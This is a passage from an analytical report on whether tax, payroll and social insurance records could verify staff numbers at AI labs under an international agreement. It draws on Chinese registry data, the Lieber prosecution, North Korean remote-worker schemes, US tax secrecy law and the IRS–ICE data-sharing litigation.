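Matching would be easy from a declaration that included a Chinese citizen's identity number, which is also their taxpayer identification number and so identifies exactly one person. It would be difficult from a research paper, because papers in English give Chinese names in Latin letters, and many different Chinese names have the same spelling. Even Exovera's list of DeepSeek's 11 core staff gives Peiyi Wang's name only in Latin letters. Papers also leave out the home towns that helped the American economists find inventors. The tax office would do better to start with everyone DeepSeek and its affiliates pay, because only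 a handful of those few hundred people will have names with the same spelling.

### People who never worked there

Employers in China sometimes report wages for people they have never employed, because false wages reduce their tax. Companies generally pay 25% tax on their profits and can deduct wages, while each worker's first 5,000 yuan a month is free of income tax. A company that invents jobs for 100 real people at 5,000 yuan a month adds 6 million yuan a year to its reported costs and saves 1.5 million yuan in tax. The 100 people owe no tax on the false wages unless they have other income.

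Many people discovered this in 2019 through the tax administration's new mobile app, which shows users which employers have reported paying them, and how much. Chinese media reported that students at Huaide College, part of Changzhou University, had found themselves listed as employees of companies they didn't know. A user can dispute an entry in the app by stating that they never worked for the company or that they have left it. The tax office can then question the company.

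If a lab's declaration were compared with its tax returns, false employees would look like staff whom the lab had failed to declare. Insurance records would help to identify them, because a company that invents employees to save tax has little reason to pay insurance for them, so most would appear only in the tax file. Interns and consultants would show the same pattern, though, so the verifier would still need to speak to some of the people who appear only there.

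The app is less useful against a government that wants to mislead inspectors. People who have agreed to lend their names won't complain, and nobody will receive an alert about a colleague who is missing from the returns. But the app lets people see their own records without asking an employer, so a researcher could open it during an interview and show the inspector who had reported paying her. That would be a simple check on a lab's declaration.

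### Who is missing from the headcount

An honest company's insured headcount can be well below its real staff numbers, often because an agency pays the contributions. In China, workers may need to pay into a city's scheme to get local benefits such as health cover and, in some cities, to be allowed to buy a home there. A Hangzhou company with two engineers in Chengdu may therefore pay a Chengdu agency to insure them, and they count towards the agency's total. In labour dispatch, an agency hires workers out to other companies and is their employer of record.

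Dispatch agencies file separate records. 上海市人力资源和社会保障局 (2025), Shanghai's human resources and social security bureau, told all licensed dispatch agencies to submit a report on their 2024 business and audited accounts by 31 March 2025. A verifier would still need the agencies' client lists, as with American payroll firms.

Some employers pay no social insurance contributions, or pay them on less than the full wage. Sometimes workers agree to this because they would rather have the cash. China's Supreme People's Court has tried to end the practice by ruling that such agreements are void from September 2025. Underreporting wages doesn't change the headcount, but leaving workers out lowers it. This is probably a small problem at leading AI labs, whose researchers have other offers and good reason to insist on proper insurance. It would be a bigger one at a start-up or a data-labelling firm.

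The insured headcount is of little use for a large company with many businesses. The Taiwanese report that put DeepSeek at under 200 people gives 2,000 for Doubao, ByteDance's AI business. ByteDance also owns TikTok and has a very large staff and many legal entities. If it moved 300 engineers to work on a secret model, its total insured headcount wouldn't change.

Universities and military bodies don't appear in the company register because the State Council's regulations apply only to enterprises. Tsinghua University and the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, therefore have no company annual reports. Their staff can work on frontier AI while on ordinary public payrolls. A state that wanted to hide a project from readers of the register could run it at one of these institutions.

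### Access from abroad since 2023

Foreigners have found it harder to use Chinese company data since 2023. News agencies reported that spring that Wind, a financial data provider in Shanghai, had stopped giving some overseas clients details such as companies' ownership. Users abroad also lost access to some commercial platforms that offer searchable copies of the official register. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained its local staff. In July a revised counter-espionage law extended the offence of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security, without defining these closely.

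The information is still available despite the restrictions. Exovera drew on two Chinese platforms, Qizhidao and Qixinbao, for its profile almost two years after the first reports, and Yicai Global was still publishing Tianyancha's data in English in April 2026. An outside verifier could probably still get DeepSeek's next insured headcount, if necessary through someone in China. Access could end without warning, so a verifier would be wise to save the figures every July. Comparing them could also reveal a sudden fall, such as from 400 to 40, which might mean that a company had moved its researchers to an affiliate.

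## Hidden foreign pay and false names: the Lieber case and North Korean remote workers

Even when a wage report states a payment correctly, the worker may have another job that goes unreported, or the report may name the wrong person. American prosecutors have dealt with both problems. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a second employer in China that filed nothing in the United States. In a separate group of cases, North Koreans worked remotely for American companies under other people's names, and the companies, unaware of this, reported the wages under those names.

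### Lieber's contract in Wuhan

Lieber chaired Harvard's chemistry department and studied nanoscience. His research group received more than $15 million in federal grants between 2008 and 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. In 2011 he also became a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology, and a year later he signed a three-year contract with it under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme for recruiting scientists from abroad. Harvard didn't know about either agreement.

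An FBI agent, Robert Plumb (2020), in *Criminal Complaint*, set out what the second contract promised:

- a salary of $50,000 a month before tax, in proportion to the time Lieber worked at the university
- a living allowance of 1 million yuan after tax, then about $158,000, spread over three years
- 11 million yuan, about $1.74 million, for a joint laboratory and its research

In return, Lieber was supposed to work at or for the university for at least nine months a year, publish in its name and supervise its students.

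The contract is a poor guide to what he earned. Three years at the full rate would have brought him $1.8 million, but he told Harvard's lawyers that he had always refused to spend more than seven days a year in China. The Harvard Crimson's *In Day 5 of Trial, Investigators Say Lieber’s Alleged False Statements Impeded* (2021) reports that an IRS agent estimated at the trial that declaring the Wuhan income would have added $7,600 to his tax for 2013 and $15,200 for 2014. At the federal rates of 28% to 39.6% that well-paid Americans faced at the time, that tax implies roughly $60,000 to $80,000 of income over the two years.

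Lieber said his Chinese bank account held roughly $200,000, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless much of the money arrived in other years or the agent counted only part of it. Even after a criminal investigation, the public evidence gives no reliable total for his pay.

### What his tax filings revealed

Lieber's American tax filings did not show his pay from Wuhan. Harvard had to report what it paid him, but a Chinese university doesn't file a W-2 for work done in China, so the IRS could learn about that income only if Lieber declared it or someone else passed the information on. His accountant testified that nobody had told him about the Wuhan pay and that he had dealt only with Lieber's wife when preparing the couple's joint returns.

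Americans must also report their foreign bank accounts in two places. The annual tax return asks whether the taxpayer has an interest in, or signature authority over, an account abroad, and in which country, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) explained in an unrelated indictment. Americans whose foreign accounts together held more than $10,000 at any time in the year must file a separate Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts (FBAR). Both rely on the account holder's honesty, although many foreign banks now also send account data to governments.

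Lieber and officials of the Wuhan university opened his account during a trip there in 2012, and the university paid part of his salary into it. He filed no FBAR for 2014 or 2015. Lieber himself gave the figure of about $200,000 for the balance in those years, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023).

The investigation began in early 2018, when the Defense Department, which funded some of Lieber's research, received what its investigator called open-source information linking him to the Thousand Talents Plan. She interviewed him that April, believed him and closed the inquiry. In November the National Institutes of Health, another funder, asked Harvard about the same link and was also satisfied with the reply. The FBI arrested Lieber in January 2020 for making false statements to the two agencies. Justice Department prosecutors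 added the tax and bank account charges about six months later, in an indictment that replaced the first one.

An outsider could have found the connection years earlier. In December 2011 a professor in Wuhan sent Lieber a proposed website for the joint laboratory that showed Lieber's photograph and named him as laboratory director. Harvard officials learned about the laboratory in early 2015 and objected to the use of Harvard's name. A verifier looking for researchers with a second employer abroad would do better to start with websites and publications than with tax returns.

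### The evidence that proved the pay

The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported from the trial that FBI agents found emails and documents showing the payments when they searched Lieber's office and home. In October 2012 an employee of the Wuhan university asked Lieber whether he wanted his pay in a bank account or in cash. In January 2014 Lieber asked for about half of his salary in dollars and the rest in the account. He received emails in November 2015 and January 2017 saying that the university had put his salary on his bank card, although the three-year contract had expired in July 2015. Plumb took the last email as a sign of a possible further agreement.

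On the day of his arrest, Lieber told the FBI that he had not received the money, then changed his account when agents showed him the contract, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Lieber Told FBI He ‘Wasn’t Completely Transparent’ in Prior Interview* (2021). Documents showed that he received half of his pay in $100 bills on his trips to Wuhan. He estimated the cash at between $50,000 and $100,000 and admitted that he had not declared it or paid tax on it.

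Lieber's lawyers argued that the evidence against him was weak. Mukasey Frenchman LLP's *Motion for a Judgment of Acquittal* (2022) pointed out that an FBI agent with no personal knowledge of the events had spent two days reading about 75 emails to the jury. The prosecutors called no witness from Wuhan, and their copy of the Thousand Talents contract was unsigned and full of errors. They relied on a separate email to show that Lieber had signed a contract. Raymond (2021) reported that his lead lawyer told the jury the prosecution lacked the evidence needed to prove the charges.

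The jury convicted Lieber on all six counts in December 2021: two of making false statements, two of filing false tax returns (for 2013 and 2014), and two of failing to report the bank account. The judge upheld the verdict in September 2022. On the bank account counts, she cited the accountant's letters about the reporting rule, which she said Lieber had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Judge Denies Harvard Professor Charles Lieber's Request for a New Trial* (2022). The defence had argued that he never signed the January 2015 letter.

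In April 2023 the judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in custody, two years of supervised release with six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution to the IRS. The government had asked for 90 days in prison and a $150,000 fine.

The defence's complaint about missing documents is useful to anyone designing an inspection. A payroll record from the Wuhan university would have shown when it paid Lieber and how much, without the need for 75 emails. The Chinese tax office may have had such a record. The contract stated the salary before tax and the allowance after tax, which suggests the university expected to deduct Chinese income tax and report the payments.

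The American tax returns became useful only after investigators had the other evidence. Joining the Thousand Talents Plan was legal, and prosecutors did not accuse Lieber of espionage, but signing returns that left out the income was a crime. An AI agreement that required researchers to declare all their employers could work in a similar way. It would make concealing a job an offence, though investigators would still have to find the job by other means.

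### Pay through a relative's account

Even a bank record may not name the person who was paid. The IRS's *U.S. citizen indicted for filing false tax returns* describes a San Jose man surnamed Huang who had worked for a company in Milpitas, California, for more than 15 years. Prosecutors alleged in 2022 that he had also worked for companies in China for at least six of those years, and that two of them paid him through a Chinese bank account in his sister-in-law's name. They charged him with leaving the income off his tax returns for 2016 to 2020.

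If the allegations are true, a search for foreign accounts in Huang's own name would have missed the relevant one. The Milpitas company's wage reports could still have been correct, because it did employ him.

### North Koreans on American payrolls

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing IT workers, many of them based in China and Russia, in remote jobs at foreign companies. The workers use stolen, borrowed or invented identities, because American sanctions make it illegal to employ them. The US Justice Department has prosecuted a number of the Americans and others who helped them. Its announcements in 2025 give these figures:

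| Case | Companies | Identities | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman of Arizona, sentenced in July | 309 in the US and 2 abroad | 68 stolen | More than $17 million in revenue |
| A group with members in New Jersey, charged in June | More than 100 | More than 80 | More than $5 million in revenue |
| Five people whose guilty pleas the department announced in November | More than 136 | More than 18 | More than $2.2 million in revenue |
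| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland, sentenced in December | At least 13 | His own | More than $970,000 in salary |

The figures should not be added together, because the cases may overlap. They also include only the cases investigators had found, so they are a minimum for the number of false names on American payrolls.

The employers' filings named the wrong people, because a company that believed it had hired a particular American reported wages under that person's name and Social Security number. In the Chapman case, the Justice Department said that companies had reported millions of dollars of income to the IRS and the Social Security Administration in the names of real people who had not earned it. When it first announced the charges in May 2024, it said more than 35 Americans had false tax liabilities as a result.

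In a hypothetical case, a nurse in Ohio earns $70,000 from a hospital, while a software company in Texas pays $120,000 to someone using her identity. The IRS receives W-2s for both jobs under her Social Security number, but her tax return lists only the $70,000. It may ask her for the tax on the other $120,000. Until she disputes this, the records show her holding both jobs.

Checking that the name matches the Social Security number doesn't reveal the problem, because both belong to the nurse. She might notice it herself, since Americans can look up the earnings the Social Security Administration has recorded for them, much as Chinese taxpayers found false employers in their tax app. Unlike those employers, the Texas company has a real job and a real worker, and it reported the wrong name in good faith.

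Vong's arrangement was harder to detect because he lent his own identity, so he had no reason to complain about the wages on his record. He was an American citizen, and at least 13 companies hired him between 2021 and 2024. The Justice Department said that people overseas did the software work those companies paid him for.

Someone who holds many jobs at once may still stand out, because the National Directory of New Hires would show several full-time salaries in the same quarter, even if the companies were in different states. Some people hold two jobs, so the pattern would only be a reason to investigate. It would not appear if a person lent their name for only one job.

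AI companies can also be victims of these schemes. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that one victim of the New Jersey group was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and that someone overseas had gained access to its restricted technical data. A company deceived in this way cannot give inspectors an accurate staff list, even if it is willing to cooperate.

### What a wage report proves

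A wage report proves that an employer reported paying a named person a certain amount for a certain period. It is good evidence that the employer thought it had a worker of that name, unless the employer had a reason to lie. It doesn't prove that the named person did the work, and it doesn't cover pay from anyone else.

Comparing wage reports with a personnel declaration doesn't reveal false names or hidden foreign pay. Suppose a lab declares 900 people and its wage reports list the same 900. The lab probably compiled both lists from the same personnel files, so a false name in those files appears on both. A researcher who also works for a foreign lab is on both lists under her own name, with the correct salary from the declaring lab.

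Inspectors could look for false names by meeting a random sample of the staff in person, checking their identity documents and asking about their work. If 18 of the 900 were fronts for somebody else, a sample of 50 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 about an 88% chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a front when they meet one, which is easier when the named person knows nothing about the job than when someone like Vong has agreed to pretend to do it.

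Interviews are less reliable for detecting a second employer. When the Defense Department's investigator interviewed Lieber, he denied his links to the Thousand Talents Plan, and she believed him. To find hidden foreign pay, the inspectors would need records from the other country, where the employer or its bank may have reported the payment.

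## Tax secrecy in law, and the dispute over sharing US tax data with immigration enforcement

An IRS employee who gave an AI lab's wage reports to a foreign inspector would usually be committing a crime. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main American tax statute, makes almost everything the IRS holds on taxpayers confidential and lists the exceptions. In 2025 the IRS gave tens of thousands of addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people, so courts have had to decide how far one of those exceptions goes.

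### What section 6103 protects

Congress wrote the current rule in 1976. Until then, a president could open tax returns to other departments by executive order. Edwards (2026), in one of the ICE rulings, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, traces the change to Watergate and the Nixon White House's attempts to harass people on an "enemies list".

The Internal Revenue Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* counts a form that one person files about another, such as a W-2, as a return. It defines return information more broadly, to include a taxpayer's name, address and identification number, the source and amount of their income, and any other data the IRS collects to work out their tax. The ban on disclosure applies to every federal employee who obtains this information in their job, so the Social Security Administration can't hand out W-2s either.

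Data that can't be linked to a particular taxpayer is not return information. The IRS could therefore probably tell a verifier how many people the ten largest labs reported in total. It couldn't give the number for a single lab, because the lab is also a taxpayer.

Information that taxpayers supply about themselves, called "taxpayer return information", has stronger protection than information from other sources. A W-2 wage report seems to have the weaker protection in an inquiry about the worker, because the employer supplied it. It seems to have the stronger protection in an inquiry about the lab, because the lab filed it and it records the lab's own payments. An FBI agent investigating one researcher could therefore get her wage data without a judge's approval, while an agent investigating the lab would need a court order.

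Section 6103 doesn't cover the wage records that employers file with state unemployment agencies. Federal regulations require states to keep these records confidential, but allow them to share the records with American public officials who need them for their duties, or with others if the worker gives informed consent.

The Internal Revenue Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it a crime for current and former federal employees, and for contractors, to break tax secrecy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In January 2024 a judge imposed it on Charles Littlejohn, a former IRS contractor who had leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. Victims can also sue for at least $1,000 per disclosure. Since 1982 they have had to sue the government rather than the employee, according to the IRS manual.

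### Which exceptions a verifier could use

Most of the exceptions are for American agencies. These are the ones closest to what a verifier would need:

| Exception | Who can receive the data | What they can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, 6103(c) | Anyone the taxpayer names | Whatever the taxpayer agrees to release |
| Non-tax crime with a court order, 6103(i)(1) | Federal staff working on that case | Returns and all return information |
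| Non-tax crime with a written request, 6103(i)(2) | Federal staff working on that case | Information that did not come from the taxpayer, plus name, address and number |
| Terrorism, 6103(i)(7) | Law enforcement and intelligence staff working on the threat | Similar information on request, or more with a court order |
| Tax treaty, 6103(k)(4) | The competent authority of a treaty partner | What the treaty allows, normally for tax purposes only |

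A foreign or international inspector couldn't use the two exceptions for non-tax crimes. American investigators could use them to enforce an AI agreement only if Congress first made breaking it a federal crime. They would also have trouble sharing the results, because the data is "solely" for the staff on the case. A verifier might see some of the data if prosecutors used it as evidence in open court.

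A judge can issue a court order only after finding reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the data may be relevant. The investigators must also have no other reasonable way to get the information. A written request needs no judge, but it must come from a senior official such as the head of the agency, and must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under investigation and the reason the data may be relevant.

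The need for a name would be a serious obstacle to finding undeclared staff. The invented lab in the first section declared 900 people and had 1,400 on its wage reports. Investigators could make written requests about any of the 900 whom they suspected of a crime, but not about the 520 undeclared people, because they wouldn't know their names.

The terrorism exception is the only one in the table that mentions intelligence agencies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would build American verification on the intelligence services, but those services couldn't use this exception to get a lab's payroll unless the project was connected to a terrorist threat.

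The treaty exception covers only foreign tax offices, so an international AI agency doesn't qualify. A foreign tax office that received wage data for tax purposes generally couldn't pass it to arms inspectors. Without a new law, a verifier who wants records straight from the IRS would therefore need the taxpayer's consent.

### Access by consent

Mortgage lenders already get tax data by consent. The borrower signs a form, and the IRS sends a transcript of the borrower's tax records to an approved company, which passes it to the lender. The statute that allows this doesn't require the recipient to be American. The recipient may use the data only for the purpose the taxpayer agreed to, and needs the taxpayer's permission to pass it on. The IRS can refuse if the release would seriously impair tax administration.

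Suppose all 900 people on the lab's declaration signed such a form. The verifier would find the 20 people whom the lab didn't pay, and would see whether anyone else had filed a W-2 for them. It still wouldn't learn about the 520 undeclared people, since the lab wouldn't ask them to sign.

The lab's own consent would be more useful. A company can authorise the release of its returns, and the statute lets a corporation's board designate someone to inspect them. That would clearly cover the quarterly Form 941, which includes the headcount. It is less clear whether a lab can release W-2s without the workers' signatures, because the forms contain the workers' return information as well as its own. When partners inspect a partnership's return, Congress bars them from seeing lists that identify other people. An AI agreement could avoid the question by requiring consent from both the lab and its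 staff.

The verifier could ask the lab for copies of its W-2s, since section 6103 doesn't stop an employer from sharing its own files. But a dishonest lab could leave some out. Copies from the IRS would show what the lab had filed.

Staff might feel they had no real choice if their jobs depended on signing. Governments already accept this in some cases, such as when candidates for senior federal posts sign waivers that let the IRS report on their tax affairs. A worker might also refuse for a harmless reason, such as not wanting an inspector to see freelance income, so the form should cover only wages from the employers under inspection.

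### How the IRS came to share addresses with ICE

On 18 February 2025, ICE asked the IRS to help find about 700,000 people under final orders to leave the country. At the time, the IRS rejected requests for addresses alone. The law required an agency to include the person's address in its request, so the IRS reasoned that the law wasn't meant for agencies seeking only an address. Its staff guide had said so since at least 2012.

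ICE also asked for the addresses of 7.3 million people. IRS lawyers concluded that section 6103 wouldn't permit this, according to the plaintiffs' complaint in *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent Jan. 30 2026 Filing* (2026).

On 7 April 2025, the two agencies signed a memorandum based on the written-request exception and on a law that makes it a crime to wilfully stay in the country for more than 90 days after a final removal order. For each person, ICE had to give the IRS a name and address, the tax period, the crime under investigation, the date of the removal order, and the ICE staff personally working on the case. The IRS would check each request and return any that didn't meet the legal requirements. The memorandum also allowed others to see the data if they needed to, including clerks, supervisors and staff of other federal agencies working under ICE's direction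 (IRS and ICE, *IRS ICE MOU April 2025*, 2025).

ICE sent a file of about 1.28 million people, and on 7 August the IRS sent back the last known addresses of 47,289 of them, or 3.7%. The low rate doesn't show how many of the 1.28 million were in IRS records, since the IRS released an address only if ICE's details matched.

The IRS matched people in two ways. Most people in the results, 42,695, matched on name and identification number. For these, the IRS didn't compare ICE's address with its own. The computer only checked that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a ZIP code. District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington noted that "Don't Care 12345" would have passed, Courthouse News reported.

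The government told the judge that a single ICE employee had received the roughly 47,000 results. It argued that someone could be "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation that began with a broad look at the agency's data. The judge disagreed, reading the phrase to exclude people who merely pass information on. Her November 2025 ruling, *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), found that the IRS had probably adopted an unlawful policy of sending confidential addresses to ICE in bulk. She ordered the IRS to stop unless it followed the statute strictly.

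An AI verifier could face the same problem. International inspectorates tend to have a central office that receives declarations and data, then assigns cases to inspectors. If Congress copied the wording of the crime exceptions into an AI law, that office couldn't lawfully receive the wage reports unless its own staff were working on each case.

### Stopping ICE from using the data

Kollar-Kotelly's order bound only the IRS, because the plaintiffs hadn't sued ICE, which still had the addresses. Four community organisations had brought a separate case in Massachusetts against the IRS, ICE and the Social Security Administration, among others. On 5 February 2026, in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Talwani (2026) ordered ICE and its parent department not to look at, copy or act on the data.

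She didn't issue an order against the Social Security Administration, which receives employers' W-2s, because the evidence didn't show that it had shared tax information with ICE or was likely to.

Six days later the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had been defective. Some address fields contained "Unknown Address", and others lacked a street name or number. The IRS estimated that these defects affected less than 5% of the 47,289 people, or fewer than about 2,400.

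Kollar-Kotelly's count was much higher, at 42,000. *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026) reported her response on 26 February. Her figure covers everyone matched by number, because the IRS hadn't checked any of their addresses before releasing the ones it held. The two figures are compatible because the IRS counted the addresses that turned out to be bad, while the judge counted the times it had failed to check.

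### Why two appeal rulings went different ways

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on 24 February 2026 and against it on 8 September. The judges decided different questions in the two cases, and one of them, Patricia Millett, heard both.

In the February case, the plaintiffs sued before the IRS shared anything, so the judges had only the memorandum to consider. The plaintiffs argued that an agency could never use a written request to get an address alone. Edwards, writing for the court, held that they would probably lose, because the statute specifically lets an agency obtain a taxpayer's name and address through a valid request. The IRS's earlier view didn't matter, since courts must now interpret statutes for themselves. He also found that the memorandum was a policy statement, which the plaintiffs couldn't challenge under administrative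 law. The court expressly gave no opinion on what the agencies had done after signing it.

In the September case, the court looked at the procedure the IRS had used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the judges found it probably unlawful because ICE didn't have to supply any address and the IRS didn't limit the data to staff personally and directly engaged in an investigation. The memorandum and the statute both required the address and the limit on staff. The February ruling had listed the same conditions, so the September court didn't have to contradict that ruling.

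Judge Cornelia Pillard, who wrote the September opinion, criticised the IRS for reviewing records automatically, without looking at individual cases, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. She called the government's complaint that the order would get in the way of law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". At the earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had agreed that the way the IRS carried out the programme didn't comply with section 6103, but called that an error rather than the policy itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

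FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reported that the court also warned officials they were "on notice twice over" and that wilful disclosure could bring civil and criminal penalties. The government doesn't owe damages for a disclosure based on an honest misreading of section 6103, but it would be hard to claim such a misreading after two rulings against the procedure.

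Both D.C. Circuit decisions were about temporary orders, so neither settles the lawsuits. The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. At the hearing on 7 October, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it seek almost anyone's tax records (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

The February ruling is encouraging for an AI agreement because it means an American court will probably accept a data-sharing arrangement that follows a clear exception in the statute. But written terms do little if nobody checks what the agencies do. The memorandum had the right safeguards, and the IRS ignored several of them in the first big transfer. An AI law should let an independent auditor look at a sample of requests before any data leaves the tax office.

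### Tax secrecy in other countries

Other countries leave different gaps in their secrecy rules:

| Country | Main rule | Exceptions relevant to an AI agreement | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 | Consent; criminal investigations; intelligence services | Up to two years in prison |
| Germany | Section 30 of the Fiscal Code | Consent; compelling public interest, including national security | Up to two years in prison |
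| China | Article 8 of the Tax Collection Administration Law | Few in the law itself; other laws give state bodies access | Disciplinary action |

In Britain, consent has to come from everyone the information is about, so a wage report would probably need the signatures of both the lab and the worker. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a senior tax official had breached taxpayer confidentiality by discussing a film investment company with two journalists in an off-the-record briefing.

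British law gives intelligence services broader access to tax data than American law does. Under an anti-terrorism act of 2001, the tax office may give them information to help with any of their functions, not only those connected with terrorism. If Britain joined an AI agreement and gave its intelligence services the job of finding secret labs, they could probably get wage data under this act. An international inspector could not, and the rules limit what the services can pass on.

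Germany's Fiscal Code has the most flexible exception. A tax office can disclose information when there is a compelling public interest, such as preventing serious harm to the common good or a danger to national security. A government that saw an undeclared frontier AI project as such a danger could argue that the exception applied. Routinely sending an inspector lists of everyone at a law-abiding lab would be harder to justify. German tax offices must also help other authorities fight illegal employment, so German law already allows the use of tax data to check who works where.

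Chinese tax offices must keep taxpayers' information confidential, but this duty mostly protects people against outsiders and would do little to stop a Chinese security agency from getting DeepSeek's payroll. A foreign verifier faces a much stronger barrier, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval. The government can grant that approval, for example under a treaty, so the verifier's access would depend on the government it was checking.

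Norway, Sweden and Finland make people's incomes public. Norway's tax office publishes taxpayers' income, wealth and tax, which anyone with a Norwegian login can search. Since 2014 people have been able to see who looked them up, and the number of searches has fallen sharply. Finland releases its figures every autumn, and newspapers print lists of the top earners.

A verifier could use these figures to spot a researcher in Oslo whose income had tripled, but not to find out who paid her, because they show only her total income and tax. The employer's wage report stays secret even in these countries.

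### Whether secrecy makes people pay

The usual argument for tax secrecy is that people report their income more honestly if they trust the tax office to keep it confidential. Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, one of the groups that sued the IRS, said after the September ruling that trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayer information. The argument is strongest for immigrants without legal status, who risk deportation if ICE learns where they live. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, estimated in 2025 that sharing data with ICE could reduce federal tax revenue by about $313 billion over ten years.

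That was a forecast, and it's much harder to measure whether filing fell after the IRS shared the data. Total filing numbers would hide even a large fall among immigrants, because most Americans had no reason to change their behaviour. A better measure would be returns from people who use the tax number the IRS gives to those without a Social Security number. But those returns could also fall because of deportations, lower immigration or lost jobs, or because Congress made many of these filers ineligible for the child tax credit in 2025. They would also leave out the many people without legal status who work under someone else's Social Security number.

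Studies of publishing incomes give mixed results. When Norway put its tax lists online in 2001, business owners in places where the lists had been hard to get reported about 3% more income, according to the economists Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen. Being visible to neighbours seems to have made them more honest. Japan used to publish the names of people who paid more than a certain amount of tax. Slemrod and other colleagues found that many people who would have been just above the threshold appeared to report less to stay off the list.

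Publishing tax data is different from giving it to an agency that can deport the taxpayer, so we can't learn much from either study about sharing data with ICE. But the Japanese result suggests that labs would keep pay just below any threshold they knew a verifier was using.

The argument is weaker for ordinary wages because employers withhold tax from them. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of such income, compared with about 55% of income that nobody else reports to it. An AI researcher at a large lab can't easily hide her salary, even if she distrusts the tax office. Sharing her wage report with a verifier would be more likely to affect how she reports income from outside jobs, where Lieber and, according to prosecutors, Huang left gaps.

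Defenders of more sharing also point out that American tax secrecy already has many exceptions. State tax offices can get federal returns, and other exceptions cover child support, benefit programmes and missing children. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax, thought there were too many exceptions and recommended repealing some. An exception for AI inspections would not be the first to allow tax data to be used for something other than tax.

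The existing exceptions are limited to specified recipients and purposes, and most keep the data inside the American government. Congress would have to decide whether to send the names and pay of thousands of researchers to a body that answers partly to China. Many of those researchers are immigrants, and they have recently seen the IRS give ICE tens of thousands of addresses under an agreement that promised individual checks.

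## Requests under tax treaties and information exchange agreements

Tax offices already ask each other about named people, including what an employer paid them. According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi* (2025), 139 countries and territories exchanged information on request in 2024. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that writes many of the world's tax standards. This channel would suit a verifier because governments use it to share wage data even when they don't trust each other much. But the agreements exist to collect tax, which determines who may ask and who may see the answer.

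### The three agreements

Article 26 of the OECD Model Tax Convention is a template for exchanging information. Most treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice follow the OECD's model or a similar one from the United Nations. The model binds countries only once they put it in a treaty, and the version they signed then applies, so a treaty from the 1980s may have much older wording than the current model.

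The OECD wrote the 2002 model Tax Information Exchange Agreement for pairs of countries without a full tax treaty, typically a large economy and a tax haven with little or no income tax. The model has a bilateral version, which two countries can adapt, and a multilateral version. According to the model's introduction, the multilateral version takes effect only between countries that have named each other. Both versions provide for exchange only on request. The OECD's *Model Protocol for the Purpose of Allowing the Automatic and Spontaneous Exchange* (2015) is an optional addition for countries that also want to exchange data in bulk or volunteer information.

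The Multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters is a treaty in its own right, which the OECD and the Council of Europe, a European intergovernmental body separate from the EU, opened to their members in 1988. A 2010 protocol opened it to all countries, and by May 2023 it had 147 participants. The amended text, the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2011), is the only one of the three agreements to expressly cover social security contributions, although countries can opt out of that part.

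The OECD's detailed Commentary on Article 26 also affects the Convention. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, terms that the Convention shares with the 2008 version of the model should generally have the meaning the Commentary gives them.

### Making a request

A tax inspector who wants to know what a foreign company paid somebody must send the question through the competent authority, the office that the treaty names to send and receive information, rather than write directly to the company's local tax office. The competent authority passes the question to its counterpart in the other country, which finds the answer. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, collects countries' declarations of their competent authorities under the *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*. The United States names the Treasury Secretary or someone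 the Secretary designates, and China names its national tax administration.

Under the Convention, a request should state, where appropriate:

- which office started the inquiry
- the name and address of the person concerned, or other details that identify them
- the form in which the requesting country wants the information
- whether the request complies with the requesting country's own law, and whether that country has already tried its own reasonable means of finding out

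The 2002 model agreement also requires the requesting country to give the tax purpose, its reasons for thinking the other country has the information and, if known, the name of whoever holds it.

These rules make it hard for an AI inspectorate to request information through a tax office without disclosing its own role. If the inspectorate started the inquiry, the tax office would have to say so in an honest request under the Convention.

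A valid request can produce more than a wage report. If the tax files don't contain the answer, the Convention obliges the requested country to obtain it, even if that country has no use for the information. The country also can't refuse just because a bank or nominee holds the information. To answer a question about a researcher's pay, a tax office might therefore have to get the lab to hand over her contract, which might describe her job.

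The 2002 model gives the requested country 60 days to point out defects in a request and 90 days to send the information or explain the delay. The Convention sets no deadline, but a country that refuses must give its reason.

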